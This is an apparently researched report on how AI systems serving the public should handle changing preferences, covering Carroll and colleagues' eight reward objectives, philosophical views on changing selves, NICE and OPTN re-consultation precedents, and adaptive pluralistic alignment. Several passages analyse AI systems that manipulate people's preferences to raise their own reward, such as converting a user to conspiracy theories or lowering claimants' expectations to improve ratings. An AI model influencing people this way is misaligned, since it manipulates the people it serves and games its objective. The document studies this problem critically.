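Other people reject the example for the opposite reason, that it's obvious which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues answer with a second story that has the same numbers. Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana, yet the two tables are identical, so no rule based only on the scores can treat the cases differently. In a public service, the same table could describe reminders that annoy people into having a cancer screening they are later glad of, or a phone line that goes unanswered until claimants give up ringing.

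### Eight possible targets

When a person's preferences change over time, any objective for an AI system serving them has to specify whose judgement counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find a flaw in every one.

| Objective | Who judges the system's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Often makes influence pay |
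| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Gives free rein to influence, because the person from before the change has no say |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Locks in the starting values and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop beyond that course, and can still lead to influence |
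| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at each step, but the system may not alter the natural evolution | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Makes the system less capable and leaves influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody selects as the right one | Somebody has to select it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
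| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | May allow nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It selects a policy that passes the test against inaction and cannot be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another.

The researchers worked out what a system would do under each objective in five toy problems. Leaving aside privileged reward, which depends on the choice of judge, only the constrained objective and ParetoUD never led to behaviour the researchers marked as clearly undesirable. This was mostly because the system did nothing, in all five problems under the constrained objective and in four under ParetoUD. The problems are tiny and the researchers invented the numbers, so the results show that each objective can fail, but not how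 often.

An agency that writes a value specification at procurement and never revises it is using initial reward. The system can still have reason to influence people, even though their later opinions don't count. In one of the toy problems, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, at −10 a step. Similarly, residents might ask their city for the strictest possible checks on benefit fraud and then find life under those checks intolerable. A system built to the original request would keep tightening them.

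Updating the specification periodically clearly helps, but Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not be enough to escape lock-in. Once the system has changed people's values, asking them again can simply record the values it led them to adopt.

Final reward is like judging a project by a satisfaction survey at the end of the contract. In Bob's case, this favours influencing him even when there is only one step, because he gives the score after he has been converted. Continual feedback is closer to real-time or myopic reward, depending on how far ahead the system plans.

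Under the natural shifts reward, the office would follow the preferences of people who had not been exposed to the system. This allows for ordinary social change and gives no credit for opinions that the system produced, but it also ignores what people learn from a good service. If claimants discover that an office can explain every decision in a minute and start to demand this, people who never used the system may not share that expectation, and the office would have no reason to meet it.

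ParetoUD fits improvements that hardly anyone opposes, such as correcting arithmetic errors in payments. It is a poor guide to contested questions, because a public service often can't stop while people disagree. If an organ-matching system did nothing until every possible version of the public approved of its weights, patients would die on the waiting list. Such a system should be compared with the previous allocation method, which has its own winners and losers.

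### What philosophers say about changing selves

Carroll and colleagues trace these difficulties to a long debate about individual decisions. Derek Parfit, on whose work they base the poet example, contrasted two theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. According to the self-interest theory, they should do what will be best for them over their whole life, even if it conflicts with what they want today. Parfit thought that in practice no one could settle the matter from a neutral point outside time, because people always make their judgements at some particular time.

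A public body has the same limitation. Officials in 2026 can try to allow for what the public will expect in 2036, but those same officials will make the forecast and decide how much it should count.

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience makes forecasting look even harder. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values in ways they can't fully appreciate beforehand. On Carroll and colleagues' reading, Paul concludes that there is no rational basis for choosing such a change, because people lack the relevant values beforehand and acquire them only through the choice. If moving to automated public services is transformative in this sense, a consultation held before the move asks people to judge a life they can't yet picture. A pilot would reduce this problem by letting a few thousand people try the service and describe it to everyone else. But the problem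 would remain in part, because the pilot may also have changed what those people want.

Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. His theory gives each past, present and future self a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Applied crudely to Bob's ten steps, with weight *w* on Bob as he started and 1 − *w* on the conspiracy theorist, the two options are worth:

$$\text{inaction} = 100w - 1000(1-w), \qquad \text{influence} = -1000w + 1000(1-w)$$

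Inaction wins only if *w*, the weight on Bob's original preferences, is above about 0.65. Equal weights sound fair but would favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the converted Bob has more intense preferences. The method makes the value judgement visible, as weights do in organ allocation, but someone still has to justify the weights chosen. Carroll and colleagues add that if the weights are reassessed at every decision, even reasonable ones can produce contradictory plans. Paul was also unconvinced by the theory.

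Both philosophers have also helped develop tests for when an institution may nudge people. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can itself cause the later approval that is meant to justify it, and suggested that people should approve both before and after. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test and fails Pettigrew's, which counts in favour of Pettigrew's. However, Diana's exercise also fails Pettigrew's test if she is tired whenever she is asked.

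Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite on this question, looks at how a change of values comes about instead of comparing the values before and after. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or reverse it. The score tables leave this information out. Nudging Diana is easy to defend if she hired the trainer and can switch it off. Bob's conversion is harder to defend if he never asked for conspiracy theories and can't see why they keep appearing. Preventing people from changing their values can also be illegitimate, so a system that holds the public to its old views should be judged by the same criteria.

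In a benefits office, claimants might come to accept automated decisions because the office explained them well and let anyone who was unhappy ask for a caseworker. They might also accept them because no caseworkers were left. Approval could reach 80% in a survey either way, but only the first case gives the office a good reason to treat that approval as a new standard. Many real cases would fall in between, such as when a department doesn't force people to use its app but makes every alternative slower.

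Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest a way to involve the public in this judgement. People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, as when someone wishes they had no racist instincts. They also have "preference-change preferences" about how others may change their minds. A survey could ask about these directly, for example whether a government chatbot may encourage people to manage without a caseworker. The answers can also change, and a system may influence them, so the same problem arises with these preferences. But people might consistently object to hidden persuasion even while their views on benefits policy shifted.

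*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control to chatbots in real use, turned a similar distinction into a written rubric. A change counts as genuine learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. A change is also acceptable if it came from correcting a factual mistake. The feeling of authenticity is weak evidence because thorough manipulation could also produce it, so the assessment has to rely mostly on the user's reflection. The rubric is also designed to detect distortion within a single interaction, whereas a public service is more likely to change people over years of short, unremarkable contacts, none of which would look suspicious alone.

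### From one person to a public

Carroll and colleagues think their model would adapt easily to a society, with the changing reward function representing the combined preferences of a group. The equations would look much the same, but the arguments about whose judgement should count apply less well to a society.

A person who gives something up for their later self will be there to receive the benefit, and can later blame or forgive the self who made the choice. In a public, different people may bear the burdens and receive the benefits. If an allocation system learns to satisfy 90% of patients at the expense of the other 10%, a better average does not compensate the 10%. Using a weighted sum of past and future selves' preferences is debatable for one person, and applying it to a population is also open to every objection to trading one person's interests against another's.

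The public also gains and loses members, which weakens the claim of its past preferences. Someone who promises at 25 to look after their health can reasonably hold themselves to it at 35, but adults who set a rule in 2026 have a weaker claim over people who were eight at the time and had no vote. An agency may still owe something to former members of the public who can no longer speak for themselves, such as keeping a promise about how it would use their medical records.

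Changing membership also creates a gap in the before-and-after approval test. If 15% of adults are new after ten years, the agency can't ask them what they thought beforehand, and it can't ask the people they replaced what they think now. Ammann's criterion has a similar gap because it assesses how somebody's values changed, while many newcomers grew up with the system and formed their first expectations around it. For them, it matters whether they had other examples to learn from. An agency could keep some available by offering a human caseworker on request or publishing how other countries run the same service.

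A system can also change who counts as its public. Suppose that 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 40 are not, and that 20 of the dissatisfied users stop using the service. Satisfaction rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. The model of a single person doesn't cover this case, because the person judging the system can change but can't leave. An agency that consults only its current users will miss the people with the strongest complaints, so it should consult the public as a whole.

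An average can hide changes in the range of views people hold. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) takes up Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith's point that a range of responses that covers a society's views at one time may not cover them later. For example, a chatbot that represented the three main positions on a question in 2026 might miss a fourth position that 20% of the public held by 2032.

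The public case is easier in one respect. Once the system has converted Bob to a conspiracy theory, nobody can observe what he would have been like had he never seen one. A public, however, usually includes people who have never used the service, which allows a comparison with users. The comparison is imperfect because non-users differ from users in other ways and hear about the system from friends and the news, but it is still better evidence than anyone could have about one person.

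### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with negotiated standards for its role instead. They accept that when preferences change because people learn facts or think harder, a system could serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This doesn't work when values change through drift, choice or upheaval, since neither the old nor the new values are better informed. Giving a weight to each period of a person's life runs into the difficulties above, and it also neglects the unity that makes those periods one person's life.

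Developers training a language model already often ask people to judge its answers by standards for what an answer should be, such as whether it is helpful, harmless or true. An annotator can judge an answer helpful without personally wanting it. Similarly, a claimant can dislike a decision and still agree that the office reached it properly. For a benefits system, the standards might include giving correct information, treating like cases alike and offering reasons that a claimant can challenge.

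Such standards help when preferences change because they are usually more stable than satisfaction and can directly restrict how a system influences people's preferences. For example, a good caseworker doesn't teach claimants to expect less to make the job easier, and a rule against doing so applies whatever claimants later say in a survey. A benefits system that raised its ratings by lowering expectations would break this rule, even though it would succeed if judged by real-time reward.

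The standards also don't have to follow the majority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that some groups might have a veto, or that the people most exposed to a harm should have more say about it. They want agreements that each party could justify to the others. Where there is no actual agreement, they would let designers use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This avoids a lot of negotiation, but it is risky in a public service because the agency that wants to deploy the system would often be the one judging what everyone else would accept.

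They want AI that adapts as norms and institutions evolve, but they say little about how the standards should change, including who decides that a norm has evolved and what counts as evidence. Without answers, an agreed list could become another of the static targets that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises.

AI systems can also influence norms, because people learn norms largely from what they see institutions do. A system that handles most of a country's benefit claims will be one of the main examples they see. If it never gives reasons for small deductions, people may conclude that small deductions don't require reasons. If an agency then updated the norm to match, it would be turning the system's existing behaviour into a standard.

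As a rule of thumb, the agency can compare users with people the system hasn't reached. If both groups want to change a standard, the system's influence is unlikely to be the reason, and the agency can go ahead. If only users want the change, they may have learned something useful or got used to something bad, so the agency should ask for their reasons and check whether they had alternatives. If only non-users want it, users may have stopped expecting something they are owed. For example, non-users might insist on a human hearing that most users no longer think to request. Users' satisfaction would then be a poor reason to abolish the hearing.

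The final decision must still be made by a body that can give reasons in public and that the people affected can challenge. None of the eight objectives in the table can replace this body, because each already assumes an answer to whose judgement should count, which is the question the body exists to debate. For ordinary standards, the body should normally side with today's public, because they have to live with the results and, unlike past or future publics, can correct a mistake.

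### Should some things stay fixed?

There is a strong case for keeping a few basic rights out of this process, such as equal treatment, a way to appeal, and a reason for any decision that does serious harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. People who have been treated poorly for years may ask for very little. A system that followed their expectations would give the least to the people it had treated worst, while fixed rights would stay the same however little people expected.

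Some rights are also needed for changes in preferences to be legitimate. Ammann's criterion requires that people can redirect the process that is changing them. In a public service, they can do this only if they know what the system does, can complain about it and can reach someone with the power to alter it. If the public came to accept the loss of appeals, it would lose one of the main ways of discovering that this was a mistake.

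Rights work better as limits on what an AI system may do than as quantities for it to increase. A fixed right resembles what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, which can still lead a system to influence people. For example, a system told to maximise how secure people feel in their privacy might make them care less about privacy. A rule against sharing medical records without consent gives the system no incentive to change anyone's mind.

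One objection to permanently fixing today's list of rights is that it would repeat the mistakes of earlier generations. A British list from 1950 would hardly have protected gay couples, and nobody writing it could have foreseen automated decisions about benefits. A partial answer is to keep the right itself fixed but let its practical meaning develop. Equal treatment, for example, can stay on the list while people come to recognise new forms of discrimination. An agency can also make it easier to add a protection than to remove one. These measures don't settle every case, because a new right for one person can restrict another person's rights. For instance, a right to see exactly how an organ-matching system ranked every patient would expose other patients' medical details.

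## Asking the public again at intervals

Two health care formulas have been in use long enough to be useful precedents for re-consultation, which means putting the questions to a new sample of the public each time. Both turn opinions about what matters into numbers that affect who gets treated, though neither is an AI system.

### One full cycle

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. It has to compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug, so it measures both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in perfect health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts as less. NICE then works out what each additional QALY costs:

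$$\text{cost per QALY} = \frac{\text{extra cost of the new treatment}}{\text{extra QALYs it provides}}$$

The public decides how much a year in poor health counts. Patients fill in a questionnaire called EQ-5D about five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A "value set" converts their answers into one number, on a scale where perfect health is 1 and being dead is 0. The first UK value set rests on interviews from 1993 (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*), with data from 3,395 people (Jonker, 2024, *The impact of demographic change on value set validity and obsolescence*). NICE was still using these values in 2026.

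A new version of the questionnaire prompted the new consultation, though nobody had measured a shift in opinion. In 2009 EuroQol, the foundation behind the questionnaire, released a more sensitive version with five possible answers per area instead of three, which needed its own values. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) published a set for England, based on 996 respondents, in *Valuing health-related quality of life*. NICE rejected it because independent reviewers doubted the quality of the data and the statistical modelling, criticism that Devlin and colleagues disputed. NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* warned that another valuation would be "time-consuming and expensive", but NICE eventually recommended one, with stricter checks.

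A steering group with members from universities, NICE, the health service, the health ministry and EuroQol oversaw the new study. Patients and members of the public discussed the design with the researchers. A team with no members from the study or the steering group checked the data at fixed points and tested whether it could reproduce the results, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026).

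*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,200 interviews, 92% of them by video. The sample matched the UK population on age, sex, ethnicity and social class. The interviewers used a method called time trade-off. In its basic form, a person reads a description of a health state, imagines living in it for ten years, and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the state has a value of 0.7. Participants could flag answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those answers. This removes some inconsistency of the kind that Keswani and colleagues found in people's choices about kidneys.

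The interviews covered only 102 of the 3,125 states that the questionnaire can describe. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each problem lowers the value of a year, then used those estimates to calculate values for the other states. They chose between models by criteria they had fixed in advance, which leaves officials little room to adjust a number they dislike. Officials can accept the whole set of values or refuse it, as they did in 2018.

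NICE opened a consultation on the change on 15 April 2026, with estimates of which patients would gain or lose. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, that NICE confirmed the switch on 27 August. The new values apply to evaluations that start after the change. NICE will not reopen a past decision for this reason alone, so some recommendations based on what people said in 1993 could stay in force for years.

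The cycle took 33 years from the first interviews to their replacement, including eight years after the rejection of a finished value set. Careful checking caused part of this delay, but it's hard to say NICE was wrong to insist on it, because a bad value set could have misdirected spending for decades.

### Which decisions would differ

To find out what the new values would do, Biz and colleagues reran the calculations behind 39 past NICE decisions and changed nothing else. NICE summarises the results by type of medicine:

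| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that improve life without extending it | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last two columns are linked by arithmetic. If a treatment provides 37% fewer QALYs at the same cost, each QALY costs 1/0.63 times as much, or 59% more.

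The pattern arises because the new values are higher on average and closer together. Suppose the old values of two health states are 0.50 and 0.70, and the new ones are 0.65 and 0.78. A £4,000 drug that moves a patient from the worse state to the better one for a year gains 0.20 QALYs under the old values and 0.13 under the new ones, so its cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to about £30,800. A £13,000 drug that gives a patient one more year in the worse state gains 0.50 QALYs under the old values and 0.65 under the new ones, so its cost per QALY falls from £26,000 to £20,000.

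The medicines that appear less cost-effective under the new values include treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. NICE cautions that the estimate for this group is based on 11 results and that a small price cut could offset much of the change. Its confidential price data suggest that few patients will lose access. The trade body's review of 71 appraisals was more pessimistic, and Lamb warns that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them.

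This cannot all be attributed to a change in what the public wants. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary by a British health economics research organisation, notes that anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, mobility and self-care count for less, and pain is still the greatest concern. But the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistics changed at the same time. For instance, the old formula took an extra 0.269 off the value of any state with an "extreme" problem in any area, and Biz and colleagues count 211 such states out of 243. A modelling choice like this can lower a state's value considerably even if nobody's opinion has changed.

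Population ageing explains almost none of the change. When Jonker reweighted the original British answers to match the age and sex mix of 2022, no deduction in the formula changed by more than 0.01. The reweighting assumes that people of a given age and sex still think as their counterparts did in the 1990s, which a new consultation has to test.

Evidence from Asia makes it more likely that public opinion really does change. Liao, Yang and Luo, in *Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets*, compared two rounds of the five-level questionnaire in China, from 2012 and 2023, and two in Singapore, about nine years apart. In the first round, the worst mobility problems lowered the value of life most in China, and the worst anxiety or depression did in Singapore. In the second round, the worst pain lowered it most in both countries. Interview technique had improved between rounds and the populations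 had changed, so Liao and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to preferences. But both rounds used the same questionnaire, so this comparison is cleaner than the British one.

### Kidneys in the United States

In the second precedent, the public has more frequent chances to comment but much less control over the numbers. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors to American patients. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees it.

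The revision that took effect in 2014 had begun more than ten years earlier. After a series of public hearings, the board asked a committee in 2004 to study how many years of life a transplant would add. OPTN then held public forums in Dallas in 2007 and St Louis in 2009, with a written request for information in between. The board approved new rules in June 2013, and OPTN put them into effect on 4 December 2014. Staff and committee members kept finding passages that needed correction.

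Later revisions came faster. In 2019 OPTN proposed giving priority to patients within 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) of the donor's hospital, and moving children and past organ donors further up the list. WashU's *Transplant Surgery*, a hospital's guide to the resulting 2021 policy, describes three years of drafting and three rounds of public comment, with contributions from thousands of people. In 2023 another policy restored waiting time to Black patients whom race-based estimates of kidney function had disadvantaged for decades. That makes three substantial revisions in nine years, compared with none for the British health values over the same period.

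None of these revisions began with a survey that found a shift in public opinion. The 2019 proposal, for example, was meant to align the rules with a federal regulation and make access fairer between regions. The 2023 policy corrected a known injustice. Public comments could change a draft, but they did not produce the weights.

OPTN tried something closer to the British method in 2022, when it planned to replace its categories of patients with a single score. Between 27 January and 23 March, anyone could help set the proposed score's weights on OPTN's website. Larkin (2022) reports the results in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*. Participants saw short profiles of two patients, such as one who could no longer have dialysis and one who had waited 10 to 15 years, and rated how much more one deserved priority, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). Pairing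 each of the eight considerations with every other gave 28 comparisons.

The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns these ratios into weights. Suppose someone rates urgency 3 times as important as waiting time and 6 times as important as living nearby, and rates waiting time twice as important as living nearby. The ratio is then 6 : 2 : 1, and dividing each number by the total of 9 gives weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method uses the weights that fit them best. In the 2022 exercise, medical urgency ranked highest and living near the donor's hospital ranked lowest.

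Only 431 people took part. Professionals from transplant hospitals made up 65% of them, patients 10%, and the general public, together with anyone who fitted no other group, 1%. Larkin says this was not a public opinion survey. The analysts also published a version that gave six groups equal influence, but the group that included the public had only about four people. Each of them would count roughly 65 times as much as a hospital professional, so a single unusual answer could noticeably shift the result.

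The kidney committee was to consider the weights alongside its own priorities and the law when choosing which combinations to test in simulations. It never finished a formula. In 2025 HRSA found problems with organs being offered out of order and told OPTN to pause this work, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). If the committee resumes in 2027, the answers it uses will be five years old.

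### A calendar or a trigger?

Jonker notes that there is no generally accepted expiry date for a value set, and the British record suggests what happens without one. A public body could commit to a fixed date for asking the public again, or wait for a sign that opinion has changed.

Suppose that opinion on some question drifts by *d* percentage points a year, and that *D* years pass between the decision to consult and the new specification going live. If the body consults every *T* years, the lag just before each update is:

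$$\text{lag}_{\text{calendar}} = d\,(T + D)$$

If it instead runs a small yearly check and starts a full consultation once opinion has moved by *h* points, the lag is roughly:

$$\text{lag}_{\text{trigger}} = h + d\,D$$

If opinion drifts by 1 point a year and the delay is three years, the lag reaches 13 points under a ten-year calendar and 8 under a 5-point trigger. If opinion drifts by only 0.2 points a year, the calendar keeps the lag to 2.6 points but means paying for a full consultation every decade to find very little. The trigger would not prompt a consultation for 25 years. Shortening the delay reduces the lag under both rules, and in the British case it might have helped more than anything else.

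Triggers have weaknesses that these formulas leave out. If each yearly check asks 1,000 people, chance alone will produce a gap of 5 points or more about one time in 40 when support is near 50%. A second check before the full consultation would rule out most of these false alarms. More seriously, a trigger depends on answers to questions that somebody thought to include, so it can't detect a new value. The agency also decides whether a borderline result counts, and an agency that likes its current system has a motive to wait.

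Even when people agree that a change is needed, other work can take priority. NICE (2026), in a progress report on its methods, mentions an update that its reviewing group had recommended but that was not selected during business planning. A date fixed in law or in the system's contract would be harder to postpone.

The two rules work best together. A small yearly check can bring a consultation forward, and a fixed date ensures that one happens even if the check doesn't prompt it. The results from China and Singapore suggest that ten years is a long maximum gap between consultations. The maximum for a chatbot should probably be shorter, because people's experience of the technology is changing much faster than their experience of pain.

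There should also be a way to act before consulting the public in an emergency. OPTN (2026) records that its board changed the rules for lungs by emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months. This is reasonable if the board can still reverse the decision in response to the comments.

### Consultations on AI models

AI developers have also begun to consult the public, though about general-purpose models rather than particular public services. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the widely supported rules into a written "constitution" and trained an experimental model on it. Roughly half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The new model matched a comparison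 model on language and mathematics and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI published its own exercise in August 2025. About 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested questions, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It revised some passages where people disagreed with the document and left others unchanged. The exercise directly changed the written principles, but its effect on the models' answers is harder to trace.

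Both were single rounds, so neither can show whether people's views were changing. The Collective Intelligence Project has come closer to re-consultation with its Global Dialogues. Since 2024, it has asked around 1,000 people across dozens of countries about AI several times a year. But the project does not run a major model, so a shift in the answers affects a working system only if a developer or a government chooses to act on it.

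All three exercises also leave open how to turn the public's answers into changes to the system, a step that is nearly automatic for health values. If 70% of people said that a government chatbot should tell them which of two benefits suits them better, the Government Digital Service couldn't simply enter that figure into GOV.UK Chat. It would have to rewrite the instructions, the step that redirects requests for advice, and the ideal answers. Each rewrite involves judgement, such as how confident the chatbot must be before it recommends anything. The agency could show its draft answers to some of the participants and ask whether this was what they meant.

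### Objections to asking again

Cost is the most practical objection to repeated consultation. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that if realigning a system is expensive, developers will delay or skip it, and the system will keep its old values. She proposes asking new participants a small, carefully chosen subset of the original questions and fitting the existing model to their answers. This makes frequent updates affordable, but the subset has the same limits as the original questions, so an occasional full consultation is still necessary. Fatigue is less of a problem when each sample is new, because a survey of 1,200 people reaches fewer than one in 40,000 British adults. It does affect the patient groups and charities that answer every official consultation, and an agency can help them by consulting on several matters at once.

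Low turnout matters mainly because of who stays away. The 431 participants in the kidney exercise would have been enough for a rough survey if OPTN had drawn them at random. Recruiting 40,000 volunteers with the same mix would have reduced random error but left the bias unchanged. Interviewing a sample that matches the population, as Rowen and colleagues did, costs more per answer but removes much of this bias, though it still misses people who refuse every invitation. A benefits agency should therefore also interview some claimants through advice centres and report their answers separately.

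Whoever writes the questions strongly influences the answers. The kidney committee chose the eight considerations before anyone outside could weigh them. The EQ-5D questionnaire has kept the same five areas since 1990, and someone who cares most about fatigue has nowhere to record it. Small changes of wording also matter. Four days into the kidney exercise, the organisers rewrote the description of a "very nearby" patient to make clear that the other patient's kidney would need a very long flight, so early and late participants judged slightly different choices.

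The form of the question can even reverse the result. Value sets come from asking people about their own health, and the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life. But OHE points out that when researchers ask how the health service should share out its resources, many people prefer better quality of life to longer life for patients near death. Both answers are sincere, so a consultation that asked only one of the questions would miss part of what people believe.

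An agency can give participants some control of the agenda, as in Anthropic's exercise, where participants wrote the proposals themselves. It can also publish its questions in draft and ask the contested ones in both a personal and a social form. Answers to new questions can't be compared with earlier rounds, so the agency could do as survey researchers do and keep a fixed core of questions, with room for additions.

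A larger worry is that relying on an average can override a minority's interests. If a condition affects one adult in 500, a sample of 1,200 will include two or three people who have it, and everyone else will be imagining what it is like. NICE's assessment found that the new values may disadvantage people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, some of whom the law protects as disabled. NICE promises training and briefings for its committees, and it will accept other measures of health if there is evidence that EQ-5D is unsuitable. These safeguards depend on committees choosing to use them. A firmer safeguard would be to interview extra people from the affected groups and require a written reason for any decision that goes against those groups.

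Some protections shouldn't wait for a consultation. Black kidney patients had a claim to their lost waiting time whether or not a majority ranked it highly. Restoring that time did not fully solve the problem. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, followed by a renewed decline that experts link to barriers to getting on the list.

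Panel members who spend several days hearing from experts may reach better-informed views, but they also become less representative of the public. If support for automated decisions rises from 50% to 70% within the panel but stays at 50% among the public, the agency can't claim that 70% of the public supports them. To find out why the panel's views changed, the agency could give the same briefing to half of a new random sample. If support is higher in the briefed half, the information probably caused the change. If it isn't, the panel's discussions or organisers may have.

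It is better to have a panel shape the questions and a representative sample answer them. The British study did roughly this. Patients and members of the public helped with its design, but the values came from the 1,200 interviews. Where the panel and the sample disagree, the agency should publish both results and explain which it followed. It may have good reason to follow the panel on a technical matter, such as how to measure errors. There is a stronger case for following the sample on how claimants should be treated, because people who have never attended a briefing will have to live under the rule and need to be able to recognise it as fair.

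## Updating a model to new values without rebuilding it

A public body can learn from a consultation what people now want, but somebody still has to change the system. How hard that is depends largely on choices engineers made years earlier.

In his 2018 paper on the five kinds of value change, van de Poel also proposed three features that help a technology cope with such change: adaptability, flexibility and robustness. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) explains these features for engineers. A technology is adaptable if its owner can change its parts or settings. It is flexible if people can use it in different ways without altering it, like a thermostat that a household can turn up. It is robust if it still works well enough when people rank or interpret their values differently.

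GOV.UK Chat is fairly adaptable because the Government Digital Service can rewrite its instructions and replace the model. The helplines make the wider service flexible, since anyone who stops trusting the chatbot can phone instead.

Robustness is harder to specify. Van Der Weij and colleagues want a design that is "good enough" under several sets of values, and suggest picking the one with the best average score across them. These standards can conflict. Suppose a benefits office scores full automation at 10 if people care most about speed and 4 if they care most about accuracy, while software that drafts decisions for officials scores 6 either way. Automation has the higher average, 7 to 6, but a score of 4 may be unacceptable. The office should set a minimum score and compare averages only among designs that meet it.

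Engineers also call a machine "robust" if it keeps working when conditions change. Van Der Weij and colleagues warn that pursuing this kind of robustness can make a technology less adaptable. For example, a sealed formula that runs identically for ten years is dependable but hard to revise.

### Shared components and personal weights

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment is a design for adaptability. It divides a reward model into a large part that stays fixed and a small part that developers can refit cheaply. The score that person *n* would give to output *i* is a weighted sum:

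$$R_n(i) = w_{n1}v_1(i) + w_{n2}v_2(i) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(i)$$

Each *v* is a shared component that scores the output on one dimension along which people's preferences differ, and each *w* is the weight this person gives that component. Developers learn the components and the first participants' weights together from a large set of comparisons that records who made each choice, then freeze the components.

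Suppose a government chatbot has two components, brevity and advice. Answer A lists two benefits and recommends neither, so it scores 2 for brevity and −1 for advice. Answer B compares them and recommends one, so it scores −1 and 2. Maria's weights are 0.6 for brevity and −0.2 for advice, which gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of −1.0. Tom's weights are 0.2 and 0.7, so he gives A −0.3 and B 1.2. (Components learned from data have no such labels, and it can be hard to work out what they measure.)

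Describing a new person takes only *K* numbers, whereas a separate reward model would have millions. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate the *K* numbers.

### A jury that votes

The language model drafts several answers to each question. A jury of personal reward models, each representing a real participant, ranks all the drafts. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick the answer the user sees.

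The choice of voting rule matters partly because language models tend to write near-duplicate answers. Suppose 60 of 100 jurors want the model to recommend a benefit and 40 don't. If the model drafts three similar answers that recommend one and a fourth that doesn't, the 60 might split 25, 20 and 15. Under plurality voting, where the answer with the most first choices wins, the answer without a recommendation wins with 40. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest votes and passes those votes to the jurors' next choices, so a recommendation wins by 60 to 40. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting for this reason.

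Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback also involves a kind of hidden vote. Freedman cites a proof that pooling everyone's comparisons in one reward model amounts to a Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking and can give minorities too little influence. With an explicit jury, an agency can show which answer each juror preferred and which would have won under another voting rule.

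To update the system, developers ask new jurors, recruited in the same way as for any re-consultation, a small selection of the original questions. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best fit each juror's answers. It includes a penalty for large weights, because otherwise the weights of someone who answered with perfect consistency could grow without limit. The new jurors then join the pool. If jurors in 2026 mostly resemble Maria and those in 2032 mostly resemble Tom, the chatbot will start recommending benefits without anybody retraining the language model.

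### A test with three simulated centuries

Freedman had no data on future values, so she simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She set by hand how much they valued six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. She divided each century's people into two groups. In the 16th, for example, three quarters were traditionalists and the rest reformists.

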